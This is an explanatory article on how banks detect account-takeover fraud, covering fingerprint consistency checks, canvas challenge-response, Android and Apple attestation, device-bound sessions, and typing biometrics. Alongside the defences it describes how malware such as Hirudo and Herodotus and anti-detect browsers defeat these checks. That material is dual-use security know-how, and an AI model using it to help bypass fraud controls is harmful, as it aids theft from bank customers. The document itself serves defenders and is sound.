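| A browser whose fingerprint matches no real browser | Yes |
| A browser whose fingerprint stays the same when the user-agent changes | Yes, unless the two happen to agree |
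| A browser that changes its underlying engine to suit the user-agent | No |
| An ordinary browser in a disguised environment | No |

The check relies on differences in the features that browsers support for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. *Browser Fingerprinting*, a survey by Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues (2019), describes earlier research that identified browsers by these features, which could differ even between successive versions of the same browser. Browser Polygraph uses a cruder measure. It mostly counts the properties of each of JavaScript's standard objects, such as Element, which represents a part of a page.

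Kalantari and colleagues started with 1,006 objects and kept the 200 whose property counts varied most among browsers. They added 313 yes/no tests from earlier work and ran all 513 measurements on an online shopping platform. Many were useless because every visitor had the same value. Others varied for innocent reasons, such as a privacy extension that added two properties to the Element object in Chrome. The researchers ended up with 22 counts and six yes/no tests.

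They then condensed these 28 values into seven and used k-means to sort the sessions into 11 groups. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns each session to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its sessions. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The method did not use the user-agent strings, and the researchers looked up which browsers were in each group only afterwards. One group contained versions 110 to 113 of Chrome and Edge, and another contained Firefox 101 to 114.

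A new session is suspicious if its 28 values put it in one group but its user-agent belongs in another. To calculate a risk factor, the system compares the reported browser *s* with every browser *u* in the group *G* that the values indicate, and takes the smallest distance:

$$\text{risk factor} = \min_{u \in G} d(s,u), \qquad d(s,u) = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if the browsers have different makers} \\ \lfloor |v_s - v_u|/4 \rfloor & \text{if they have the same maker} \end{cases}$$

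Here *v* is the version number, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a session reports Chrome 112 but falls in the group containing versions 90 to 101 of Chrome and Edge. The nearest match is Chrome 101, which is 11 versions away, so the risk factor is 2. A session in the same group that reported Firefox 112 would get a risk factor of 20. Dividing by four makes the system more tolerant of small differences, which may come from an incomplete update or an extension.

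The company provided about 205,000 sessions by logged-in users from March to mid-July 2023. It had separately tagged the sessions that it linked to an account takeover within 72 hours. Browser Polygraph flagged 897 sessions.

| Sessions | Share linked to a takeover |
|---|---|
| All | 0.43% |
| 897 chosen at random | 0.22% |
| 897 flagged by Browser Polygraph | 2% |
| Flagged, with a risk factor above 1 | 3.89% |
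| Flagged, with a risk factor above 4 | 5.83% |

The flagged sessions were nearly five times as likely as the average session to be linked to a takeover. Those with the highest risk factors were more than 13 times as likely, but that group could not have contained many more than 300 sessions, because only about 18 of all the flagged sessions were linked to takeovers.

About 880 of the 205,000 sessions (0.43%) were linked to takeovers. Browser Polygraph flagged 18 of these, or about 2%. For each one, it also flagged about 49 sessions with no such link. That is too many mistakes for automatic blocking, but asking for extra proof in flagged sessions would affect fewer than one session in 200.

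These figures depend on the company's tags, which counted a session as legitimate if nobody noticed a takeover. Some of the flagged sessions may also have been failed attempts. The researchers formed the groups from the same 205,000 sessions they then checked. The takeover tags were not used in training, so the method could not have memorised them, but a test on later sessions would give better evidence of how well the flags predict fraud.

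The flagged sessions were also more likely to come from network addresses that the company did not recognise (78%, compared with 51% overall) and to have new cookies. This is weaker evidence of fraud, since honest people who use privacy tools may also hide their addresses, delete cookies and have unusual fingerprints. The paper's 99.6% clustering accuracy is the share of sessions that fell in the same group as most others with the same user-agent, not a fraud detection rate.

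In a separate test, the researchers created 53 profiles in four anti-detect browsers of the type whose fingerprint stays the same when the user-agent changes, and visited their own website with each profile. Browser Polygraph flagged 41 profiles, or 77%, and its recall ranged from 67% to 84% across the four browsers. Most of the misses occurred because the selected user-agent belonged in the same group as the browser's real engine, so the two did not contradict each other.

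The check found 77% of these profiles but only 2% of the company's takeover sessions, probably because most of the takeovers did not involve a mismatch between browser engine and user-agent. Fraudsters may have used ordinary browsers, or anti-detect browsers that matched the two.

### Asking the browser for a new drawing

A fraudster who has recorded a victim's device fingerprint can replay it because the bank asks for the same information each time. In challenge-response fingerprinting, the server varies the task, usually a canvas drawing, so that a recorded answer is no longer correct.

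*Picasso* (Bursztein, Malyshev and colleagues, 2016) used this approach at Google to check what type of device was connecting. The server sends a random starting number, which determines a series of shapes, colours and shadows. After drawing each item, the browser computes a code from the picture and combines it with the previous code. A difference of one pixel changes the final code completely. The server can make each answer take more computing power by adding drawing rounds or enlarging the picture.

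The server cannot compute the correct answer without the same type of device, so it collects answers from visitors. It gives each visitor one task whose answer it already has and some new ones. If the visitor's answer to the known task is right, the server provisionally treats the others as correct. An attacker could try to poison this collection with false answers, so the server accepts a new answer only after enough devices have given it.

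In a test with 52 million clients, Picasso distinguished Android, iOS, Windows and Mac devices with 100% accuracy. It also exposed a password-guessing attack in which requests with many different user-agents all came from one type of automated browser running on cloud computers. But Picasso can't distinguish between two phones with the same hardware and software, so it would not detect a fraudster whose device matches the victim's in both. DataDome's *The Art of Bot Detection* describes how the company uses Picasso in its CAPTCHAs and in a separate device check.

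*Morellian Analysis for Browsers* (Laperdrix, Avoine and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to recognise a particular customer's device. At each login, the browser repeats a drawing task from the previous login, and the server checks that the image is exactly the same. The browser also completes a new drawing task, and the server saves the image for the next login. The researchers estimated about 2<sup>154</sup> possible tasks, far too many for a phishing page to collect all the answers in advance.

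An attacker might instead hope that another computer would produce the same image as the victim's. To estimate the chance of this, the researchers gave one identical task to more than 1.11 million devices visiting a popular French website. They received 9,698 different images. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of devices that produced image *i*, the chance that two devices chosen at random match is

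$$P = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Laperdrix and colleagues calculated a chance of less than 1% that two devices would produce the same image. Nearly all of that chance comes from the most common image, which 9.9% of the devices produced, since 0.099 squared is 0.0098. An attacker who learned the most common answer to a task would therefore match up to 9.9% of customers. The check would be a poor defence on its own, but the attacker would also need the customer's password.

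The drawings also have to stay the same on an honest customer's device. In another experiment, volunteers installed a browser extension that repeated one drawing every four hours. Apart from a small group with unusually frequent changes, devices averaged about two changes over the first six months. Some came from ordinary updates, as when Firefox introduced its own set of emojis. Laperdrix and colleagues decided to accept only exact matches and ask for another form of proof after any change. They expected a change about once every three months.

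Their method does not stop an attacker who relays the task to the victim's browser while the victim is on a phishing page. Laperdrix and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the attack becomes harder because the victim has to be online at the right time. *Dual Study of Canvas Fingerprinting based Authentication* (Liu and Saxena, 2024) showed that relaying could defeat the method, and proposed a replacement in which the site builds a collection of drawings at registration and chooses from it at random at login. Picasso has a similar weakness, since an attacker can forward its tasks to real devices infected with malware.

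### Genuine browsers and outdated rules

Fraudsters can avoid contradictions by using a real browser and device that match the identity they present. The cloud phones described earlier have real phone processors, and malware can let a criminal act from the victim's own computer. FP-Inconsistent acknowledges that bots will get past its rules if they learn to alter attributes consistently. When every value is plausible, a bank needs other evidence of which device is connecting, such as a signed device statement.

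Kalantari and colleagues suggest looking for traces of the anti-detect browsers themselves. One product they examined left an object bearing the product's name where any web page could find it. But the makers could remove such a trace in the next version.

Consistency rules also need regular updates. A list of real iPhone screen sizes goes out of date when Apple introduces a new one, and each browser release can change what is normal. Kalantari and colleagues trained their model on data up to mid-July 2023 and tested it on browsers released afterwards. For about three and a half months, it put more than 99% of sessions from each new version in the expected group. But at the end of October, it put 98.57% of Firefox 119 sessions in the group with Chrome 90 to 101, because Firefox had changed the Element object. A company still using the old model would have given nearly all honest Firefox 119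 users the maximum risk factor of 20.

Browser Polygraph tests for this problem. A few days after new versions of the main browsers come out, it checks whether they fall in the same groups as the previous versions. If a new version falls in a different group, or if fewer than 98% of its sessions agree, the system retrains.

Retraining is also risky because the system learns what is normal for each user-agent from whatever sessions report it. Some older browsers had fewer than 100 sessions in the data, and sessions that reported Chrome 81 had Firefox-like values. The researchers corrected these cases using measurements from genuine copies of the browsers. Without this correction, an attacker who sent enough sessions with a rare user-agent might be able to make a false fingerprint look normal.

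Browser Polygraph did not cover mobile browsers because the researchers considered desktop browsers easier to imitate with existing tools. Its results therefore do not apply to customers who bank on their phones. The researchers say they could add mobile browsers by collecting the same kinds of measurements, but they did not test this.

### False alarms for users of privacy tools

Some honest people alter their fingerprints to prevent tracking. As the security company Castle points out, Firefox, Brave and Samsung's browser randomise canvas results, so a bank that relied on canvas alone would suspect many legitimate customers. Laperdrix and colleagues expected people who use such protection to make an exception for each website that used their drawing test.

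Kalantari and colleagues found that Brave had the same user-agent as Chrome 111 but different property counts. The Tor Browser, which hides a user's location by sending traffic through several other computers, had the same user-agent as Firefox 102 but very different counts. Browser Polygraph checks for this kind of contradiction.

FP-Inconsistent tested its rules with five privacy tools. The rules flagged every request from Tor because the time zone reported by the browser did not match the location of the network address. Without these rules, DataDome also flagged every Tor request and 41% of the test requests from Brave, while BotD flagged none from either browser. Brave's altered values were plausible enough to pass the checks within a single request. But Brave kept the site's cookies while changing the reported number of processor cores and amount of memory, which broke some of the rules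 on changes over time. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms because they block tracking requests without altering the fingerprint.

Time-zone rules can also affect people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's network address with a server's. If a customer in Manchester connects through a server in New York, the network address and the browser's time zone normally won't match. According to MarTech Series' *Fingerprint Report* (2026), the security company Fingerprint found VPNs in about one in five of the visits it identified. It also found signs of browser tampering in 4.4% of desktop identifications in 2025, nearly double the previous year's share.

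A bank can reduce the harm by asking for extra proof, rather than blocking the session, when device signals contradict each other. In the invented detector, an honest customer with a contradictory fingerprint and no other warning signs would score only 0.08. But a browser that randomises its fingerprint may look like a new device at every login, which would raise the score to 0.50 and lead to a challenge each time. FP-Inconsistent suggests using a cookie to record that a user has passed a CAPTCHA, but this does not help people who delete their cookies.

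More detailed checks can also threaten the privacy of customers who have altered nothing. Vekaria and colleagues note that a website can use a fingerprint to link an anonymous visitor to a known user, even if the visitor has deleted cookies or turned on private browsing. Browser Polygraph avoids much of this danger by taking only a small set of measurements. Only 0.3% of its fingerprints were unique, and 95.6% belonged to groups of more than 50 identical fingerprints. The company could therefore check whether a browser was really Chrome 112 without learning much about its user. FP-Inconsistent says that bots would find it harder to change traits that arise from a device's physical hardware, but that using these traits would also make honest users easier to track.

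## Cryptographic proof of the device, the app and the session

Unlike a device fingerprint, a private key in protected hardware is hard to copy, because the phone can sign messages with it without revealing it. The bank checks the signatures with a matching public key, which does not need to be secret. Attestation uses such signatures to give the bank evidence about a phone or app, and an attacker cannot produce that evidence by copying a fingerprint.

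### Signing a fresh challenge

Suppose a customer opens a banking app to send 900 euros, and the bank wants proof that the request comes from its own app on a sound phone. The exchange has five steps:

1. The bank's server generates a random value, called a nonce, and stores it with the session.
2. The app passes on the nonce, usually with a hash of the payment details (a short code that changes if anyone alters them).
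3. The phone's protected hardware, or a service that Google or Apple runs, adds information about the key, app or phone and signs the whole statement.
4. The server checks the signature and the certificates behind it, including whether their issuer has revoked any of them.
5. The server checks that the nonce, payment details and app identity match the current request, and then marks the nonce as used.

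The nonce stops a fraudster from replaying an old statement. A statement recorded yesterday still has a valid signature, but it contains yesterday's nonce, and changing the nonce would invalidate the signature. The hash prevents someone from attaching a genuine statement to a different payment. Both protections require the server to check the nonce and the hash as well as the signature.

A nonce does not stop a live relay. The fraudster starts a session on an ordinary computer, receives a fresh nonce from the bank and forwards it to a genuine phone elsewhere, which signs it. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* calls reusing a good device's result in another environment "proxying" and advises developers not to store results for later use, because storing them increases the risk of proxying.

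A bank can make relaying harder by accepting a customer's signatures from only one phone. Google (2017) explained how. The customer signs in once with a password, the app creates a key pair in the phone's hardware, and the bank saves the public key in the customer's record. Each time the customer opens the app, the bank sends a new challenge for the phone to sign. The app can also require a fingerprint or passcode before the phone uses the key. Someone who breaks into the phone's operating system should not be able to extract the key, but malware on the phone may still be able to use it.

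This would help against the fraudster in the earlier example, who scored 0.18 by hiding the new device and the machine-like typing. If the bank recognised a device only by its registered key, copying the fingerprint would no longer make the fraudster's computer look familiar. The sum would rise to 1.0 and the score to 0.73, so the bank would ask for more proof of identity.

Fraudsters might then try to register their own phones. Someone with the victim's password and any code the bank sends could enrol a new key, and the bank would receive valid signatures from the fraudster's phone. The bank can therefore trust a key only as much as it trusts the identity check at registration.

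### Android key attestation

Before Android 7.0, a server could not reliably verify whether a phone kept a key in hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that Android's key-storage software accepted what the phone's lower-level software reported. With key attestation, the phone's hardware signs a certificate describing the key. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes a chain of certificates that connects this signature to a root key that Google holds.

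The bank has to check this chain on its own server because, as Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns, a compromised phone might approve a false certificate. The server confirms that the chain starts with a Google root and that each certificate signs the next. It then reads the key's description from the first certificate, counting from the root, that contains one. An attacker can add certificates to the far end of a genuine chain, so the server should ignore any later descriptions.

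The server must also check that the key is in secure hardware, because some older phones produce similar certificates in software and sign them with a key published in Android's source code. Anyone could have made such a certificate.

A correctly signed chain may be worthless if someone has stolen an attestation key, because the thief can use it to sign false statements about other devices. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates and usually adds a leaked key within several days of discovering it. Google may take longer if revocation would affect many phones, or if it can first give those phones new keys. A bank that doesn't check the list may keep accepting forgeries.

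Google is phasing out the keys that manufacturers install at the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning, which lets Google revoke the key of a single phone. The factory certificates on devices that launched before 2021 have expired, but Google recommends that servers continue to accept them unless they are on the revocation list. Remote provisioning uses shorter-lived certificates to limit the damage from a compromise, so servers must enforce their expiry dates.

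### Play Integrity and App Attest

With Google Play Integrity, Google evaluates the app and phone and sends back a signed verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that the evaluation includes key attestation. The bank doesn't have to interpret the phone's certificates itself, but it has to rely on Google's judgement.

According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the server should first compare the request details and time in the verdict with the original request. It can then check whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes and whether the phone is a certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, the standard device rating requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, was locked when the phone started and that it loaded a certified manufacturer's system.

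On Android 13 and later, a higher rating also requires security updates from the past year. Phones on Android 12 and earlier can get it without recent updates, so a bank that treats the rating as proof of an up-to-date phone would be wrong about some of them. Google recommends checking the Android version as well.

Google's *Make a classic API request* compares two ways to request a verdict. In a classic request, the bank supplies a nonce and its server has to reject any repeats. Google computes a new verdict each time but allows each copy of the app only five classic requests a minute. In a standard request, the app supplies a hash of the request and Google Play handles replay protection, but Google may reuse parts of the verdict.

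With Apple's App Attest, the app creates a key in the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor for protecting secrets, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app then signs later requests with the key, without contacting Apple each time. Each signature includes a counter, and the bank rejects a request if the counter has not risen since the previous request.

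App Attest gives the bank less information about the phone than Android's attestation does. Apple acknowledges that App Attest can't definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system. Blerify's *Platform Attestation*, a guide for companies that verify digital wallets, says Android and iOS have fundamentally different capabilities and advises companies to account for this in their policies. A bank that required the same evidence from both would either ignore useful information from Android or reject every iPhone.

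| | Android key attestation | Google Play Integrity | Apple App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the statement covers | Whether the key is in secure hardware, and how the phone started | Whether Google recognises the app and certifies the phone, with optional information about other apps | Whether the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app |
| Who signs | The phone's hardware, with certificates leading to Google | Google | Apple certifies the key, which signs later requests |
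| What the server checks | Certificate chain, revocation, hardware protection, nonce and app | Signature, nonce or hash, time, app and device rating | Certificate chain, nonce, app and rising counter |

### Binding a browser session to a device

Play Integrity and App Attest cover apps, but many customers use their bank's website, where stolen session cookies like those Genesis Market sold remain a danger.

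Device Bound Session Credentials, a web protocol that Google proposed in 2024, ties the session to a private key on the customer's computer. At login, the browser creates a key pair and gives the website the public key. The website issues a short-lived cookie. To get the next one, the browser must sign a fresh challenge with the private key. A stolen cookie works only until it expires, because the thief's computer cannot sign the challenge.

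Google tested the feature in Chrome during 2025 and began a general release on Windows in April 2026, with macOS planned to follow. Windows computers can keep the key in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Each website also has to add support, and customers whose browser or computer lacks the feature continue to use ordinary cookies, so a bank cannot assume that every customer has this protection.

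The protocol shows that a session is still on the device where it began, but not that the right person logged in. If a fraudster logs in with a stolen password, the website binds the new session to the fraudster's computer. The protocol also does not stop malware that acts from the customer's computer.

### Hirudo

Attestation can fail if the banking app checks the results itself instead of passing them to the bank. ThreatFabric's analysis *Hirudo* (14 October 2026) describes Android malware that replaces banking apps with modified copies and disables their security checks from inside.

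The victim installs a working shopping, short-drama or adult-video app, which later offers a fake update containing the malware. The malware requests access to Android's accessibility service, which lets apps read the screen and press buttons on behalf of people with disabilities. With this access, criminals can control the phone remotely and collect passwords, PINs and text messages.

ThreatFabric found 42 financial apps on Hirudo's list but ready-made replacements for only eight, which belonged to seven Indonesian banks. The malware has to remove the genuine app before installing its copy, because Android rejects an update signed with a different key. The victim can interrupt either step, but Hirudo opens the uninstall screen itself and operates the installer through its accessibility access. A victim who believes the update message may see no reason to stop it.

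The copy keeps almost all of the bank's code. When that code checks the app's signature, it receives the genuine app's signature, and when it looks for active accessibility services, it receives an empty list. The copy also removes the protection against screenshots, so the criminals can watch the customer using the app.

*Ваш мобильный банк — ненастоящий* (Antipov, 2026) reports that four copies ThreatFabric examined sent their Play Integrity requests to the criminals' server. According to Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo*, this server returned forged verdicts for the app to accept. Talsec sells a competing integrity check, so it has an interest in emphasising Play Integrity's weaknesses. A forged verdict would lack a valid signature from Google, so a bank could detect it by checking the signature on its own server.

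A genuine verdict from another phone would be harder to detect. If the criminals forwarded the bank's nonce to an unmodified copy of the app on that phone, the signature and nonce could both be correct. Frequent verdict requests from the phone might be a warning sign. Play Integrity can report a phone's level of requests over the past hour, and the highest level starts above 50 standard or 15 classic requests. Criminals who used one phone for many victims might reach that level, but they might avoid it by using many phones.

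Hirudo also forges key attestations with a leaked key. As TecnoAndroid's *Hirudo, il malware Android che sostituisce le app delle banche* explains, this key was already public and Google lists two of its certificates as compromised. A bank whose server checks Google's revocation list can therefore detect the forgery. The same check would miss forgeries made with a stolen key whose theft Google had not yet discovered.

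ThreatFabric recommends that banks verify integrity and attestation on the server and tie the results to the session and the operation they protect. Antipov adds that banks should not rely solely on the app's own findings about signatures, accessibility services or screenshots. The server must also refuse to proceed when the evidence is missing, or a modified app could bypass the check by leaving it out.

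A registered key would give the bank another way to notice the replacement. Uninstalling an Android app deletes its stored keys, so the modified copy would have to register a new one. The bank could then ask for strong proof of identity. This might not be enough on an infected phone, because Hirudo can read text messages and collect the PIN as the customer types it.

ThreatFabric found thousands of credential and device records in data from the criminals' server in August 2026. The number of victims is unknown. A stolen credential does not show that a bank lost money or that a forged attestation made the theft possible.

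Another malware family, Gigabud, hides from a banking app's checks without defeating each one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Gigabud creates an Android work profile, a separate space normally meant for an employer's apps, and puts a tampered banking app inside. The app's malware scan covers only that space, so it misses the malware elsewhere on the phone. Group-IB confirmed the full sequence on infected devices in Indonesia.

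### Genuine phones under criminal control

Criminals don't need to forge an attestation if they use the customer's own phone and banking app. SC Media, reporting on a study of 34 active malware families by the security company Zimperium, says mobile banking malware has shifted from stealing passwords for later use to starting fraudulent payments on the victim's device. It says 25 of these families, or 66%, allowed full control of a phone, but 25 out of 34 would be 74%. Either figure is a large majority of the families studied, but neither measures the share of fraud they cause.

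RemControl, a recent example, poses as a television app. Help Net Security's *New Android malware RemControl steals banking PINs and blocks removal attempts* (2026) reports that it targets customers of more than 30 banks in Europe, Canada and the Gulf. Criminals can see the victim's screen and tap, swipe and type remotely. The malware also redirects victims away from the settings needed to remove it.

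ToxicPanda 2.0 also abuses Android's accessibility features and can steal PINs from 140 banking and cryptocurrency apps. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps*, Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust says it "does not break Android, it operates Android". A check for a modified operating system could therefore find nothing wrong.

The invented detector would also have trouble detecting fraud in such a session. The device is familiar and the connection comes from the customer's usual location, so the new payee may be the only sign, and the score would be 0.05. Even if the criminal's remote typing looked machine-like, the score would rise only to 0.18, and the bank would approve the payment.

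Play Integrity can provide some evidence of remote control. A bank can use it to check whether other running apps have permissions that let them view the screen, cover it or operate the phone. The result distinguishes apps from Google Play or the manufacturer from apps installed elsewhere, and excludes accessibility services that Google has verified. Harmless apps can have these permissions too, so a bank that blocks every such phone may shut out people who use an unverified accessibility tool. The result can be blank, for example if the Play Store app is out of date.

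Android 17 users who turn on Advanced Protection can give accessibility access only to apps that Google has verified as accessibility tools, according to The Hacker News. This would block a common route for banking malware, but the setting is optional, and people who are easily deceived into installing a fake update may be less likely to have turned it on.

None of these checks would detect authorised push payment fraud, because the phone, the app and the customer's approval are all genuine. To prevent it, the bank needs evidence about the payee, the payment or the conversation that led to it.

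Fraudsters can also buy an ordinary phone, install the bank's app from Google Play and open an account in a false name. The phone's attestations would be valid. Play Integrity's device recall feature, which was in beta, lets an app developer store three yes/no values for a phone and retrieve them after someone reinstalls the app. A bank could use one to record that it had linked the phone to fraud. The warning might remain after the phone is sold, so the bank should not treat it as proof that the current owner is a fraudster.

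Certification also depends on the manufacturer's honesty, because a certified device can come with malware from its maker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes how the manufacturer Videostrong built a backdoor into set-top boxes, more than 1.3 million of which became part of a criminal network. The devices passed Google's tests because they loaded malicious code only after they first started. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that some had Google's Android certification and that operators could capture screenshots and inject keystrokes. These were mostly television boxes, so the case is weak evidence of how common such backdoors are in banking customers' phones.

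### Excluded devices, platform power and privacy

A secure phone may fail a bank's attestation policy. GrapheneOS is an alternative Android system designed for privacy and security, and its *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends that banks and other developers use Android key attestation to recognise it. The phone's signed statement includes a fingerprint of the key that verified its operating system, and a bank can compare the fingerprint with a list of GrapheneOS keys. The guide describes this as better than Play Integrity, which it says has to suit the "lowest common denominator" of devices.

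Accepting GrapheneOS in this way creates work for the bank, though it does not require weaker cryptographic checks. GrapheneOS regularly adds support for new phones, and the bank has to add their keys. The bank also has to decide which other systems to accept in the same way. A small bank may prefer to rely on Google's verdict, even if this excludes some customers whose phones are as secure as those it accepts.

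Phones that launched before Android 7.0 generally do not support hardware attestation, and many later models no longer receive security updates. Requiring recent updates would reduce a security risk, but it would also exclude some customers who cannot afford a new phone.

The bank could treat missing attestation as a warning sign instead of refusing service. If the invented detector gave it the same weight as a new device, an honest customer with no other warning signs would still pass the check, but would have to supply more proof when paying a new payee. This is inconvenient, though much less so than losing access to the account. The bank would need to offer a form of proof that does not depend on the same phone, such as a separate card reader.

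Dependence on Google and Apple is harder to avoid. Google sets the requirements for Play Integrity, signs the verdicts and limits an app to 10,000 requests a day by default, though a bank can ask for a higher limit. Google can also change which devices qualify, and a mistake in its evaluation could affect customers of many banks at once.

Google's *High assurance digital credentials on Android* argues that Android's standard functions for hardware attestation let any developer use the same protections, without tying users to one brand or app. This is a reasonable answer to dependence on a single phone maker, but Google still has a role because the usual certificate chain ends with a Google root. A bank that accepts GrapheneOS keys reduces Google's control over which operating systems its customers can use, but still relies on the hardware attestation.

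According to The Hacker News, Google was also due to start blocking normal installations of apps from unregistered developers on 30 September 2026, on certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule could make it harder to spread malware like Hirudo, which arrives from outside Google Play. It also burdens independent and open-source developers who distribute apps without Google's permission. ThreatFabric found some Hirudo download routes still online in October, but that does not show whether certified phones in Indonesia would install the file.

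Attestation can expose information about customers even when it contains no name. Each Play Integrity request involves Google in an interaction between the bank and its customer, and features such as device recall let the bank recognise a phone after the customer removes the app. For privacy reasons, guidance from the German interior ministry (BMI) requires digital identity wallets to use classic requests with keys obtained from Google's developer console, which let the wallet's server decrypt the verdict itself. This reduces Google's involvement, but Google still produces the verdict.

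Cryptographic proof improves security most where a bank currently relies on values that anyone can copy. A registered hardware key would prevent the use of copied fingerprints to avoid a second factor, as Lin and colleagues did, and it need not reveal the customer's fonts, graphics hardware or other apps. A bank could use a separate key for each account and ask for more detailed attestation only at registration or before a risky payment. Customers would give up less privacy than if the bank collected a full device fingerprint at every login. Those with unsupported phones could use another form of proof.

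## Imitating human typing, movement and browsing

When criminals operate a customer's own phone, its device fingerprint and attestations can still be genuine. Behavioural telemetry gives the bank separate evidence, because someone else may type, swipe and move through the app differently from the customer. Malware and automated browsers can imitate these patterns, with varying success.

### From key presses to features

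A script or app records the time of each key press and release. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) defines the interval between one press and the next as

$$F_i = t_{i+1} - t_i$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time of press number *i*. The mean of these intervals indicates typing speed, and their standard deviation indicates how much the rhythm varies. Hold time, from pressing a key to releasing it, is another common feature. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which simple automation rarely does.

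Phones can also supply the pressure and position of each touch and the movement of the phone during typing, all of which *Keystroke Dynamics-Based Authentication Using Unique Keypad* uses. A banking app doesn't always receive this information. The phone's standard keyboard handles the touches itself and passes on only the resulting text (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *ActReal*). The bank can then tell when each character appeared, but not how the finger touched the screen.

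To analyse mouse movement, software divides the pointer's path into short steps and calculates speed, acceleration and changes of direction. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so a pointer that travels 500 pixels to reach a button 450 pixels away has an efficiency of 0.9. Simple scripts may move the pointer straight to the button with no path in between. Navigation features include the order of pages, the length of each scroll and the time a user takes to react to new content.

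### Human or account holder?

A bank can use these features to check whether a human is operating the session. The model compares the session with examples of human and automated sessions, so it works even on a customer's first visit. However, a fraudster typing by hand will pass the check.

To check whether the user is the account holder, a bank needs a profile built from that customer's earlier sessions. This check can expose a human impostor, but it also creates more ways for the bank to reject an honest customer. Making the test stricter reduces false accepts, which let impostors through, but increases false rejects, which turn away the real user. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which *BioMoTouch* (2026) defines as the point where the two rates are the same.

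Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, measured this rate with 85 participants, who typed the same 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. The simplest of their four methods adds up how far each timing differs from the profile:

$$D = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - \mu_j|}{s_j}$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is a timing in the new attempt, *μ<sub>j</sub>* is its average in the profile and *s<sub>j</sub>* is its usual variation. A delay of 50 milliseconds therefore counts for more if the customer normally types steadily.

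When the profile and the new attempt came from the same week, the equal error rate ranged from 14.6% to 27.2%, depending on the method. At that error rate, the best method would reject about one in seven genuine attempts and accept about one in seven impostor attempts. The impostors were other participants typing in their usual way, so a fraudster who imitated the victim's typing might do better. Because errors are this common, a typing profile is more useful as one feature in a risk score than as a test that can block a customer on its own.

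### Herodotus

ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (28 October 2025) describes banking malware with an option for human-like typing. Its developer was advertising it for rent, and ThreatFabric found active campaigns in Italy and Brazil. Like Hirudo, Herodotus lets criminals control a phone remotely through Android's accessibility service.

Criminals who control a phone remotely often avoid its keyboard, because a poor connection makes typing mistakes likely. Their malware instead enters a complete account number at once, which can look automated to the bank. The Herodotus malware can enter the text one character at a time, with random delays of 300 to 3,000 milliseconds.

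If every delay in that range were equally likely, the average would be 1.65 seconds, and a 12-character entry, which has 11 gaps, would take about 18 seconds. A crude check for text that appears too quickly would not flag it. A check for an unnaturally even rhythm might also miss it, since the delays would have a standard deviation of about 0.78 seconds.

A profile of the customer's own typing could still expose the entry. Suppose a customer normally leaves 0.4 seconds between the digits of an account number, with a usual variation of 0.15 seconds. Herodotus's average delay differs from this by more than eight times that variation. The difference would be weaker evidence of fraud if the customer types slowly or is copying an unfamiliar number from a letter, so the bank should compare the entry with similar ones.

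ThreatFabric inferred the purpose of the delays. Other malware pauses to let a slow phone update its screen, but those pauses don't need random timing. The company did not measure how often Herodotus got past a bank's detector. It also predicts that personal models will notice the malware, but it sells fraud detection. ThreatFabric advises banks to combine behavioural evidence with checks for malware on the device.

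### Tests with imitated behaviour

Timing copied from real people can be much more convincing than arbitrary delays. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) reports tests of five classifiers using 13,000 human typing sessions and seven keystroke features. The classifiers separated people from plain automation perfectly, but when the automated typing followed human timing patterns, the classifiers accepted at least 99.8% of the samples as human.

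The attacker in this test needed data about how people type in general, but none about a particular victim. Condrey's study was about detecting AI-written text rather than bank fraud. Its classifiers were used only to determine whether a human had typed the text, so the result does not show that the same samples would match a customer's profile.

Older research suggests that attackers can learn to match another person's typing pattern. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) describes an attack using partial recordings of a victim's typing. When attackers had observed at least 50 keystrokes, imitation doubled their chance of passing as the victim on average. Some victims were much easier to imitate than others. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which people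 imitated others with the help of software feedback and succeeded at least 80% of the time. It proposes measuring whether a writer slows down at more complex content, which might be harder to forge but would be of little use for a 12-digit account number.

On a phone, motion sensors provide another check, since a real tap moves the device slightly and a software-generated one does not. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested an attack that imitated both the touch and the movement. They used recordings from 100 people: 70 for training, 10 for setting the detectors' thresholds and 20 as targets. The attacker had five genuine samples of each type of action from each target.

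The researchers had trained the six detectors on examples of the same attack, an advantage that a bank might lack. The detectors still accepted 77.5% of the imitated actions as human, while rejecting 5.2% of genuine ones. Those that used both motion and touch data accepted fewer imitations (71.1%) than those that used only touch (77.7%) or only motion (83.5%).

*ActReal* assumes that the attacker can control what the phone's sensors report, which requires more control over the phone than Herodotus gets from the accessibility service. Attestation might reveal a phone modified for this purpose. Wang and colleagues also excluded banking apps from their intended targets because those apps use other evidence. Their detectors distinguished real actions from generated ones, so the test does not measure how well a personal profile would have worked.

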